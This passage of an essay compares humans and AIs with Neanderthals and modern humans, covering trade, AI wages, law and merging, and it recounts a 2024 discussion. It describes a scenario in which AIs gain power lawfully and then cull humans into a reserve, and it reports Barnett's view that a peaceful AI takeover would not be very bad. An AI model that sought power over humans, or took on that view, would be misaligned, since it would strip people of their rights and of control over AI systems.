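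People and language models already share a good deal of culture, which makes it easier for them to understand each other and negotiate. A model may also have learned something like human sympathy along with language. But two groups can understand each other without forming a bond. Neanderthals and modern humans at Üçağızlı II made the same tools and collected the same shells, and only modern humans survived.

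Barnett describes something closer to a bond, saying he might identify more with a language model trained on his personal data to imitate him than with the human species. He adds that giving it power at the expense of "real humans" wouldn't obviously be bad. Greenblatt answered that the important question is what the imitation would do with the resources, though he was fairly sympathetic to the idea that it would behave reasonably. The Neanderthal grandmother's grandchild could grow up to care about her, but Barnett's attachment, like that of people who become fond of chatbots, might not be returned.

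Groups can trade without liking each other. Hanson argues that over the last few centuries, people have usually done better by trading with their enemies than by trying to destroy or isolate them. Trade gives each side a reason to keep the other alive, as long as the other has something to offer.

This may not last. If running an AI that does a day's clerical work costs $2, employers have little reason to pay a person more than $2 for the same work, and that person may need $20 a day to live. Hanson expects AIs to be so easy to copy that their wages would stay close to the cost of running them. He acknowledges that if AI suddenly dominated the economy, most people could lose their ability to earn a living and might starve without enough charity. He proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of assets if AI took most jobs. Owning land, energy or hardware would protect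 people in that economy, but only while others respected their property.

### Law and merging

Law can protect people from neighbours who don't care about them, and AIs that owned property might want to uphold the law to protect themselves. If some AIs took everything from humans, other AIs might worry that they would be next. But owners can also deny outsiders the law's protection, as European settlers did when they enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from indigenous peoples.

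The law can also change. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant in the 2024 discussion, worries that AIs could gain power peacefully and then decide that humans use too many resources. Without anyone breaking the law at any step, they might reduce people's rights, cull their numbers, and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve.

Barnett thinks a peaceful AI takeover would not be very bad. He imagines robots that behave and feel exactly as humans do but are made of silicon. He sees no reason to object if these robots become rich and powerful by lawful means, since we let humans do so. Cotton-Barratt agrees about the robots' rights but thinks their creators also have responsibilities. He argues that if an oracle told us a large crèche of babies would become extremely influential, we should take more care than usual over their upbringing. Barnett's robots, like his Neanderthals,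 have human feelings that a real AI may lack. Barnett accepts that a peaceful future could be worthless if its AIs had no experiences, though he doesn't consider this likely.

For humans and AIs, the closest equivalent to interbreeding is merging. Barnett told Grunewald that our best hope of surviving in the long run may be to merge with AIs, "perhaps like the Neanderthals". Cotton-Barratt thinks it may become natural, at least for a time, to count a human and an AI working together as a single agent. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain on a computer, but Hanson expects that people will eventually be able to emulate a particular person's brain, then copy the emulation and speed it up. He thinks such emulations might long remain cheaper than other AI for many tasks. An emulated woman would remember her brother and live among machines, so she would have ties to both humans and AIs.

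A hybrid child got half of its DNA from each parent, but a merged mind need not stay balanced. Suppose it begins as equal parts brain and machine, and the machine part doubles in capacity every year while the brain stays the same. After $t$ years the brain's share is

$$\frac{1}{1+2^t},$$

which is about 1.5% after six years, less than the share of Neanderthal DNA in people outside Africa. A small part can still direct a large one, as a driver does a lorry, so the brain's share of capacity doesn't settle what the merged person would want.

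People who couldn't afford to merge, or chose not to, would resemble the Neanderthal bands of the Meuse Basin, who have no known descendants, although their relatives elsewhere do. These people would be safer than those bands if the merged people stayed loyal to their families and had the power to protect them. The emulated woman might look after her brother for as long as he lived, but it is much less certain that her later copies would do the same for his grandchildren, whom the original never met.
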